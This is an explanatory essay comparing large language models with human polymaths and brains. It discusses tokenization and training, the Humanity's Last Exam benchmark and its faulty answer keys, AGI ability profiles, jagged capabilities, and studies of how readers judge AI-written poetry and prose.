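# Language models, human polymaths and the human-brain analogy

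## What is being compared: a polymath, a language model and a brain

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People use the same program to draft a sonnet, find the bug in a page of code, derive a formula in mechanics and work out why a dishwasher has stopped draining. Very few humans could do all of that competently. A person who can is called a polymath, from the Greek for having learned much, and people may be inclined to call the program one too. They often also compare language models to brains. Language models consist of simple connected units that learn from examples, and the same is very roughly true of brains, so people reason from what brains are like to what the models are or will become.

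Both comparisons have critics. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) call the models' test results a step change in solving machine-gradable text problems, but add that researchers still dispute what those results reveal about the underlying cognition. They quote David Leslie's view that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Two people could agree about the quality of every answer a model gave and still disagree about the cognition behind it. Part of the dispute is over words, and defining "range" and "like a brain" makes it easier to follow.

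### Four kinds of range

Johann von Wowern, a philosopher in Hamburg, published a treatise on polymathy in 1603 and defined it as knowledge drawn from all kinds of studies, as far as a human mind could pursue them. Modern definitions require more. Araki (2026), in *Polymathy*, describes a lifelong approach to knowledge "distinguished by the conjunction of breadth, depth, and integration". In Araki's view, all three are necessary, so extra breadth cannot make up for missing depth, and mastering several fields is not polymathy if nothing links them. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why polymathic entrepreneurs are more than “jacks-of-all trades”* gives Araki's simpler version, in which a polymath loves to learn many things, masters some of them and makes connections between them.

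For this comparison, a polymath is a person with expert command of several unrelated fields who can use one in another. This definition leaves out love of learning, which is an awkward requirement for a program. It still combines four abilities, and it is possible to have some without the others. Coverage is how many fields someone or something can handle at all. Depth is how good the work is in each field, compared with that of its specialists. Connection is using knowledge from one field to solve a problem in another, as when the mathematics of heat flow helped with pricing stock options. Acquisition is learning a new field.

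In people, coverage, depth, connection and acquisition usually go together. Someone who can talk sensibly about five sciences must have learned five sciences, probably over years, and years of study tend to leave some depth. It is therefore reasonable to infer a good deal about the other three from a stranger's wide coverage. This inference fails for artefacts. A printed encyclopaedia has vast coverage but has never learned anything, and a chess engine has more depth than any human player, but only in one field. The sonnet, the code, the formula and the dishwasher are evidence of coverage. Judging depth would require asking, for example, whether the sonnet is good by the standards of working poets. The list contains no evidence about connection or acquisition.

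### Why human polymaths became rare

Scholars in antiquity and the Middle Ages did not have to specialise. From the seventeenth century on, new knowledge arrived faster than one person could take it in, and the typical broad scholar became someone who read in many fields and was known for work in one. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, described an economic mechanism for this. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer or master a smaller area. Either way, an individual can achieve less alone, and research comes to depend on teams.

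Recent data fit part of that account. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, analysed 47,959 articles from six fields and reconstructed the earlier publications of 1,754 randomly chosen contributors. Between 2010 and 2022, team size grew by an estimated 37%, while the topics within a single paper moved slightly closer together. The breadth of established researchers hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, and the confidence interval includes zero. Over these years, the burden shows in larger teams but not in narrower researchers. However, twelve years is short for a process that runs over generations, and most of these researchers may have been narrow already. Researchers with more previous work in a paper's subfield had higher citation impact. Nee and colleagues found no clear reward for breadth,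 and no consistent shift towards generalists after 2022, when generative AI came into wide use.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) is more relevant to how people acquire knowledge. It covers 3 million scientists and their 49 million publications between 1900 and 2020. The scientists who sustained innovation throughout their careers were those who kept renewing their knowledge. They published fewer papers than other scientists and are becoming rarer.

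The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes this whole idea, arguing that a new discovery often replaces older knowledge outright, so the amount a newcomer must learn can fall. That is surely right in some cases. Chemistry students, for example, don't have to master phlogiston theory. But the argument concerns how much there is to learn within one field, and a reduction there is less help to someone who wants to be an expert in five.

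On this account, human polymaths are rare because learning takes time and people live only so long. A program that takes in text on thousands of processors at once avoids that limit, so its coverage of many subjects is less surprising than a person's would be, and weaker evidence of any other trait.

### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Tokens need not be meaningful units. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The network turns these numbers into long lists of values and blends in information from the earlier text, so "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability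 of coming next.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and score each prediction with a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log(probability given to the true next token)

Suppose the text reads "the dishwasher will not drain" and the network has processed it up to "not". If it gives "drain" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is 3.0, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this across the whole text. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a small model, with 124 million weights, whose loss was 2.9 at the end of training on web text. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.5% for the true next token, which is far better than chance because the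 vocabulary of such a model runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

A language model's breadth comes from its training text, because the same loss applies to every subject. A network has to learn something about pumps to predict the next token in a repair forum, and something about algebra to predict it in a proof. Developers choose the proportions of the text, so a model's coverage is partly an editorial decision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports a final mixture of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The team also reduced the share of subjects that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment.

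A network fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers correct this with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which outputs that score well become more likely. The score may come from human raters, from another model that imitates their judgement, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version of this training in two stages. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as an agent (carrying out tasks of many steps), each with its own examples and rewards. It then combined the specialists into one generalist by training a single model on text that model had generated, pulling its token probabilities towards those of the specialists.

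After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The training text of *Motif 3* (2026), another recent model, runs to March 2026, and information about later events can reach the model only through its context window, the text it can take into account while producing its next token. The largest Llama 3 model had a window of up to 128,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4 has a window of a million, or about 750,000 English words. Putting a repair manual in the context window can change a model's answers a great deal, but it doesn't change the weights, and the next conversation starts without the manual. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended, would require another mechanism.

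### A brain, and a lifetime of reading

Brains, by contrast, keep learning as they are used. Experience changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, and some of these changes last for years. Working on an unfamiliar pump, for example, slightly changes a plumber's brain.

A brain also gets sight, touch and the results of its own actions through a body, while a model trained on text has only descriptions of them. Keller and Eisenmann report a case where this seems to matter. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the person taking the test must say what the finder believes is inside. GPT-3.5, a much older model, handled such examples but often made mistakes when the experimenter made the bag transparent. Other researchers traced many of these errors to the model not inferring that people can see what is in a transparent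 bag, and many disappeared once the prompt stated this. Many current models also process images and sound, so this difference is smaller than it was.

Brains also learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for four hours every day will read 60,000 words a day, 21.9 million a year and about 1.3 billion in 60 years, or some 1.75 billion tokens. In 2024, Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 8,900 times the reader's total. DeepSeek has since trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion, nearly 19,000 times the reader's total.

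These figures are rough, partly because tokenizers differ. The training text of *Motif 3* comes to 12.5 trillion tokens under its own tokenizer and more than 15 trillion under each of the others its developers compared it with. The three-quarters rule also does not hold for code or Korean. But corrections of this kind will not close a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude.

The gap is harder to interpret, because the calculation counts only words. It leaves out everything the reader saw, heard and handled over those sixty years, as well as whatever evolution had built into the brain. Still, people become experts in a field after reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model, which is some reason to think that people and models learn differently. The gap also changes what should count as impressive. We would expect a person who had read for 8,900 lifetimes to be able to answer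 questions on any subject, and would be more interested in what else they had done with that reading.

### Three claims inside one analogy

People who call a language model brain-like may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that models and brains learn in the same way. Its defenders can compare next-token prediction to predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. Evidence about how each learns and from how much data, including the reading calculation, counts for or against this claim.

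A claim about internal organisation, by contrast, holds that a trained network represents and processes things much as a brain does, however it came to do so. To test it, researchers have to look inside both. The two claims are easy to confuse, and Keller and Eisenmann offer a good reason to separate them. They reject the argument that a simple training objective must produce simple processing, because evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are also simple and yet produced territorial behaviour and social bonds. If they are right, the objective does not determine what develops inside a system, so a shared objective would not show that two systems are organised alike. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure. An abacus and a pocket calculator, for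 example, solve the same problem but have little else in common. Keller and Eisenmann do see striking similarities between models and human cognition, alongside differences in senses, objectives, development, hardware and layout.

The boldest claim is that language models will follow the course human minds have followed, or will stop where they lack something brains have. Some people infer that a system with this much knowledge must soon make discoveries, as a learned person would, and others that it never will without a body. Present resemblances are only weak evidence for either forecast, because engineers can rebuild a model in ways that nobody can rebuild a person. For example, DeepSeek-V4's million-token context window is about eight times the size of Llama 3's, and the two models came less than two years apart. Engineers can also train separate models in mathematics and programming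 and then merge them, which nobody can do with people. The brain does show that a physical system can master several fields, carry ideas between them and go on learning, all on one lifetime's reading. Whether a language model can do the same, and whether it would have to become more like a brain to do it, are separate questions.

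## An examination across a hundred subjects

Coverage is the easiest part of a polymath's range to test, since it only takes questions from many subjects and a count of the right answers. For several years researchers used question sets such as Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, until the leading models scored above 90% and researchers could no longer tell them apart by their results. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI then set out to build an exam that models would fail. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). *Nature* published a later account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

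### Writing questions that models would fail

Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Every question had to have a short, unambiguous answer that an internet search would not quickly turn up. One contributor asked for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, and another asked how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The subjects include poetry, ballet and chess, but the organisers banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation, so the exam does not test the ability to write a poem.

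Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first. The organisers rejected any question the models got right. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded and refined these, and the final public set has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether a model had memorised the public answers.

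The filter more or less guaranteed that the first scores would be low. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. Blind guessing could have beaten GPT-4o, because 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8%. The *Nature* paper warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

Scores soon rose well above chance. Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% in February 2025 for deep research, an OpenAI agent that spends up to half an hour on a task. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported that the record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By May, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. Stronger models have come out since,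 so the best score in late 2026 is probably higher.

These figures are not strictly comparable. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that other tables mix results from the full exam and its text-only part, and that many exclude models that use tools. Still, a rise from 8% to over 60% in about sixteen months is too large for such differences to explain.

### Wrong answers in the key

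The filter also increased the proportion of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, 5 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19. The 5 faulty ones will probably all survive, so their share rises from 5% to 21% (5 of 24).

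FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading in light of published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, and they expect it to be a solid rather than a gas. Human reviewers could have caught such errors, but they did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

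In response, Phan and colleagues reported expert disagreement of 15.4% in one of their own audits and about 18% in another, which covered biology, chemistry and health. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for flagging a question. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, their 18% became 25%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 unphysical or incorrect answers among 99 closely reviewed physics questions.

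*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the largest effort to correct the exam. It passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the worked explanation, which has no effect on scores, so the 668 were not the only ones with correct answers. Models' accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer had changed.

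The bad keys made models look considerably less knowledgeable than they were, but had little effect on comparisons between models. The seven in the table of results finish in essentially the same order on both versions. One reason for caution is that the auditors used models' answers to help find suspect questions, so they may have paid more attention to errors that lowered models' scores than to errors that raised them. However, human experts made the final decisions.

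### What mastery of five subjects would earn

Imagine an exam with 100 equally weighted subjects. If s₁ is the share of correct answers in the first subject, s₂ the share in the second, and so on, then

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) / 100

A person who is perfect in five subjects and knows nothing about the other 95 scores 5% overall. If they scored roughly 90% in those five, the figure Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields, their overall score would be 4.5%. An expert in five unrelated fields would be one of the most impressive polymaths alive, but a model that got 8% in every subject would score higher, even though its answers would be too poor to be useful in any of them.

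No person could answer most of HLE unaided, and a model that scores 64.7% almost certainly has usable knowledge of more subjects than any human. But the score is a poor measure of a polymath. Complete mastery of one subject counts for no more than a 1% smattering of all hundred, and there is no credit for using one field in another or for being able to take up a new one. The *Nature* paper says that high accuracy on HLE would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently. The exam is also unfair to the models, because the organisers removed questions that models could answer but did not do the same for questions that people could answer.

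HLE's actual subject weights are far from equal, which complicates even the claim about coverage. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. A model could score 60% by answering every mathematics, computer science and physics question correctly and knowing nothing else. The leading models are very unlikely to be that lopsided, but the total score alone is little evidence of how evenly they know the other subjects.

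Our polymath knows nothing about the other 95 subjects, and a sensible person would leave those questions blank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE's main score gives no credit for "I don't know", so a blank and a confident invention both earn zero. The organisers separately ask each model to state its confidence and compare that with how often it is right. The early models had calibration errors above 70% and GPT-5 had 50%, because they were often confident and wrong. Some of that apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key, though. On the items that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%.

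### An educated adult as the yardstick

HLE covers knowledge that hardly anyone has. Dan Hendrycks, one of its organisers, later helped design a test of abilities that most educated people share. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. They explicitly set the standard at one such adult rather than the combined skills of all educated adults. A model could therefore know far more than any one person and still fall short of AGI on this definition.

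Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with sixteen abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and movement. Each of the remaining ten is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

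| Ability | Examples of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
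| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero in storing new long-term memories, no better than GPT-4. One would expect this of a model whose weights stay fixed after training. Almost every adult, by contrast, can remember the gist of a story they heard yesterday.

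In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 model, and several of the lower scores, such as vision, may well have changed since.

How much the total means depends on choices that psychology does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory fixes the list of abilities, but the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the rule for adding up were up to the designers. Changing the weights a little does not matter much. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would get 57 out of 110, or 52%. The adding-up rule can matter much more. An ordinary average lets strength in mathematics compensate for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that human abilities depend on one another, so that an extreme deficit in one usually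 impairs a person as a whole, and it compares models under a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability, between 0 and 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½ low scores count for more, and GPT-5 gets 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for any profile that contains a zero. That seems too harsh, since a mathematician with profound amnesia would also get zero but would plainly still have a mind. But such a person would need a lot of help to hold a job, and an average of 90% would overstate how well they were doing.

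### Jagged profiles in late 2026

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's jagged because it has very high and very low points where a human profile would not. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes this to the different pressures that shaped models and brains. The low points move as models improve. For example, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 7.

More recently, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related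 versions of the same task, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%. The weakest model scored less than 20%.

Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The prompts are also a biased sample of easy tasks, because the designers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Even so, the results are strange by human standards. Kelly and colleagues contrast them with a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. We would not expect a person who could contribute to either to have trouble counting mugs. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra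 reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

Models are uneven at professional work too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

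### Does a high score mean the same thing for a model?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that failures like these should change how we read exam scores. An exam tests a few skills, and we use the results to predict others. This works for people because someone who can do one kind of problem can usually do similar ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell gives several reasons why the prediction may fail for language models, and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

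A model may do well on an exam because its training data included the questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A model may also answer a question correctly but fail when the question is changed trivially. In an example from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

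A system can also be right for a bad reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, in part because photographs of malignant ones often included a ruler. People who write tests for humans assume, among other things, that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. If a candidate has, passing the bar exam may be much weaker evidence of how they would do as a lawyer.

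The kiwi problems were tested on older models, and the errors that Kelly and colleagues recorded suggest that the leading models now have much more trouble with pictures than with word problems. HLE's private questions offer some protection against memorised answers. But Mitchell's main point, that a high score on one task is weak evidence about performance on another, fits the late-2026 results. The two models at the top of Epoch's index may well have been the best of the six at its office tasks, but neither did well enough to pass as an employee.

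An obvious reply is that people are uneven too. A brilliant chemist may be unable to draw or have a poor sense of direction, and our imaginary polymath scored 5%. A stronger version is that psychologists derived the ten abilities from human test results, so it is no surprise that humans look fairly even when measured that way. If the list included reading a million tokens at a sitting, every human profile would look uneven.

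It is fair to say that "jagged" describes a mismatch with people and not necessarily a defect, but this does less to defend the exam scores. Much of the unevenness in people's abilities comes from what they have studied, which is easy to allow for. Nobody expects a chemist to read Palmyrene. When someone lacks a basic faculty, as in blindness or amnesia, they and the people around them usually know. But a model may fail at a slightly different version of a task it has just done correctly, and give no sign that anything is wrong. Finding out how good a model is at a particular kind of work therefore requires looking at how it does that work.

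## Poetry: what readers prefer and what experts find missing

Humanity's Last Exam has questions about poetry, but no answer key can settle whether a new poem is good. People have to judge it, and their verdict depends on the standard they use. They can ask whether the poem passes as the work of a person, whether it pleases its readers, or whether it adds something to the art, so that experienced readers would be sorry not to have it. Greeting-card verse meets the first two standards but not the third. The best-known experiment on AI poetry tested only the first two.

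### Ten famous poets and GPT-3.5

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, imitate ten poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, the only one still alive. The prompt asked for a short poem in the poet's style, and they kept the first five results for each poet, regardless of quality. They mixed these with five of the poet's own less famous short poems. Each of 1,634 readers saw the ten poems for one poet and judged which ones the poet had written. The readers got 46.6% of the 16,340 judgements right.

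The readers were right 46.6% of the time, which is 3.4 points worse than chance. With this many judgements, that gap is too large to be luck, so the readers were noticing a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggest that most of them were not used to poetry and found the model's simpler poems easier to follow, and that they took liking a poem as a sign that a person had written it because they expected to like human poems more. When they explained their choices, they complained more often that the human poems made no sense. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, the poem they most often mistook for a machine's was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". One reader objected, in capital letters, that it had not come from someone with feelings.

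In a second experiment, 696 other readers rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm, beauty and originality. Porter and Machery told a third of them that the poems were by people, told another third that they were by AI, and told the rest nothing. All three groups read a mixture of human and AI poems. Readers who were told the poems were by AI gave lower ratings, whether or not AI had written them. Readers who were told nothing rated the model's poems higher on average than the human ones.

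The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but disputes the word "indistinguishable". *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) gives a crude rule that attributes a poem to the model if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time for both the model's poems and the human ones. Davis devised it after looking at the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it was also right for 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. Davis found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the model's poems, with one arguable exception. One of the "Chaucer" imitations was just the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.

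About 90% of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less, but those who reported more experience did no measurably better. Poor taste in poetry is not new. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students unsigned poems to criticise. Quite a few praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Marginal Revolution's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) comments that the poor quality of human taste does little to weaken the result. Poor taste does seem to weaken it as evidence of how good the poems are, though not as evidence of what people enjoy.

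Passing as human is an even weaker standard, because much cruder programs could do it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which readers thought humans had written 53.8% of the poems generated by an older kind of neural network.

### Readers who know more about literature

Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, used a later model and better-prepared readers. They spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew verse in a workshop format. In each session they introduced a principle, asked for drafts, criticised them and asked for revisions. The model's weights never changed, but notes and drafts accumulated in its context window. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read six poems each, three by the model and three by established poets. The readers labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's as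 human. With only 150 judgements on each side, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. A commercial publisher later published a lightly edited collection of the model's poems.

Readers with more specialised knowledge did notice a difference in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026). Five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally each read as human poetry. Each set had one human poem, one by GPT-5.2, and one that GPT-5.2 wrote with guidance on measurable features of form, such as how closely the syntax is connected. A first place earned 2 points and a second place 1, for a maximum total of 80. The human poems averaged 48.8, the guided ones 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2. The gap between human and guided poems was not statistically significant, though this does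 not prove that they were equally natural. Still, most of what made the model's poems recognisable was fairly easy to correct once the researchers had identified it.

### Imitating fifty authors

These tests asked about authorship. The best expert evidence on quality concerns literary prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both writers and models received 20 excerpts by an author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage, and had to write up to 450 words in the author's voice. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI texts without knowing which was which. The writers never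 judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower body of text. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, trained on the author's complete works except the passage to be imitated. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| Question and type of model | Trained writers | General readers |
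|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

The paper gives most of these results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic, and the percentages for prompted models are converted from them. For example, the 74% appears as an odds ratio of 8.16 because the method in effect squares the odds of 74 to 26. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report what seems to be the same contest with different figures. In that paper, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases against prompted models, and the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. Each case is a majority vote of three experts, which magnifies a preference. If each expert independently picks the human excerpt 73% of the time, the majority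 will pick it about 82% of the time.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI, but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular devices served the meaning. General readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the writers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

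The contest was unequal because the writers had 20 excerpts to work from, while each fine-tuned model had the author's entire output. Each of those models also supplied only one excerpt, so the result depends on 30 passages. The researchers provided the content, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent it. It is still impressive that, with enough examples, a 2024 model could produce a page of prose that trained writers thought better than their peers' attempts. In interviews afterwards, many of these writers said they no longer felt able to tell good AI writing from human writing.

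### What a label does

General readers still prefer AI prose when they don't know its source. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers chose the AI passages. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested 1,682 people on short stories. Readers rated the AI stories higher, particularly when they wrongly believed a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026).

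People enjoy a text less when they are told that AI helped write it. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, keeping the text the same and varying only what readers believed about its author. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers thought AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Readers also found the work less authentic. Presenting the AI as more human, or as a person's collaborator, did not reliably help. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

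A 6.2% penalty is modest, and people may not act on it. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants were willing to spend as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written. Raj told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments provide no evidence about the quality of AI writing.

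### "The Sifter" and a poem by GPT-5

Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist and published poet, compared one of his own poems with one by a model. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) describes watching a television drama in which a dying prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had burned down two months earlier, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins nearby. He decided within minutes to write a poem called "The Sifter", but made almost no progress for three months. He wanted to include fragments of memory but couldn't fit them into formal verse. Eventually, sea grass swaying off a Swedish island reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had once translated, and he saw that the poem could have two forms. The finished poem alternates rhymed six-line stanzas with bare three-line memories.

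The next day Holyoak gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for a poem of the same length, 18 lines. It finished in well under a minute. The poem has four rhyming quatrains and a final couplet, and includes the lines "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." Without the couplet, it would fit the rule Davis devised for GPT-3.5.

Two expert poets read both poems without being told which was which. Both correctly identified the AI poem and preferred Holyoak's. One called the AI poem "pretty unoriginal and bland" and the other compared it to a "closed system of platitudes". Both noticed that Holyoak's poem had more varied stanza forms. When Holyoak asked GPT-5 to analyse his poem, which had never been online, its analysis also identified the contrast between the two forms, and he found nothing in it to dispute. But GPT-5's own poem contained no similar contrast.

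One pair of poems cannot show much about what models can write. Two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time. Holyoak chose the theme, the prompt and the judges, and he spent months on his poem, while the model had one attempt at a plain request. The Korean experiment suggests that a little guidance might have helped a good deal. The comparison does provide a clear example of how GPT-5 wrote by default, and an explanation from experts of what was missing.

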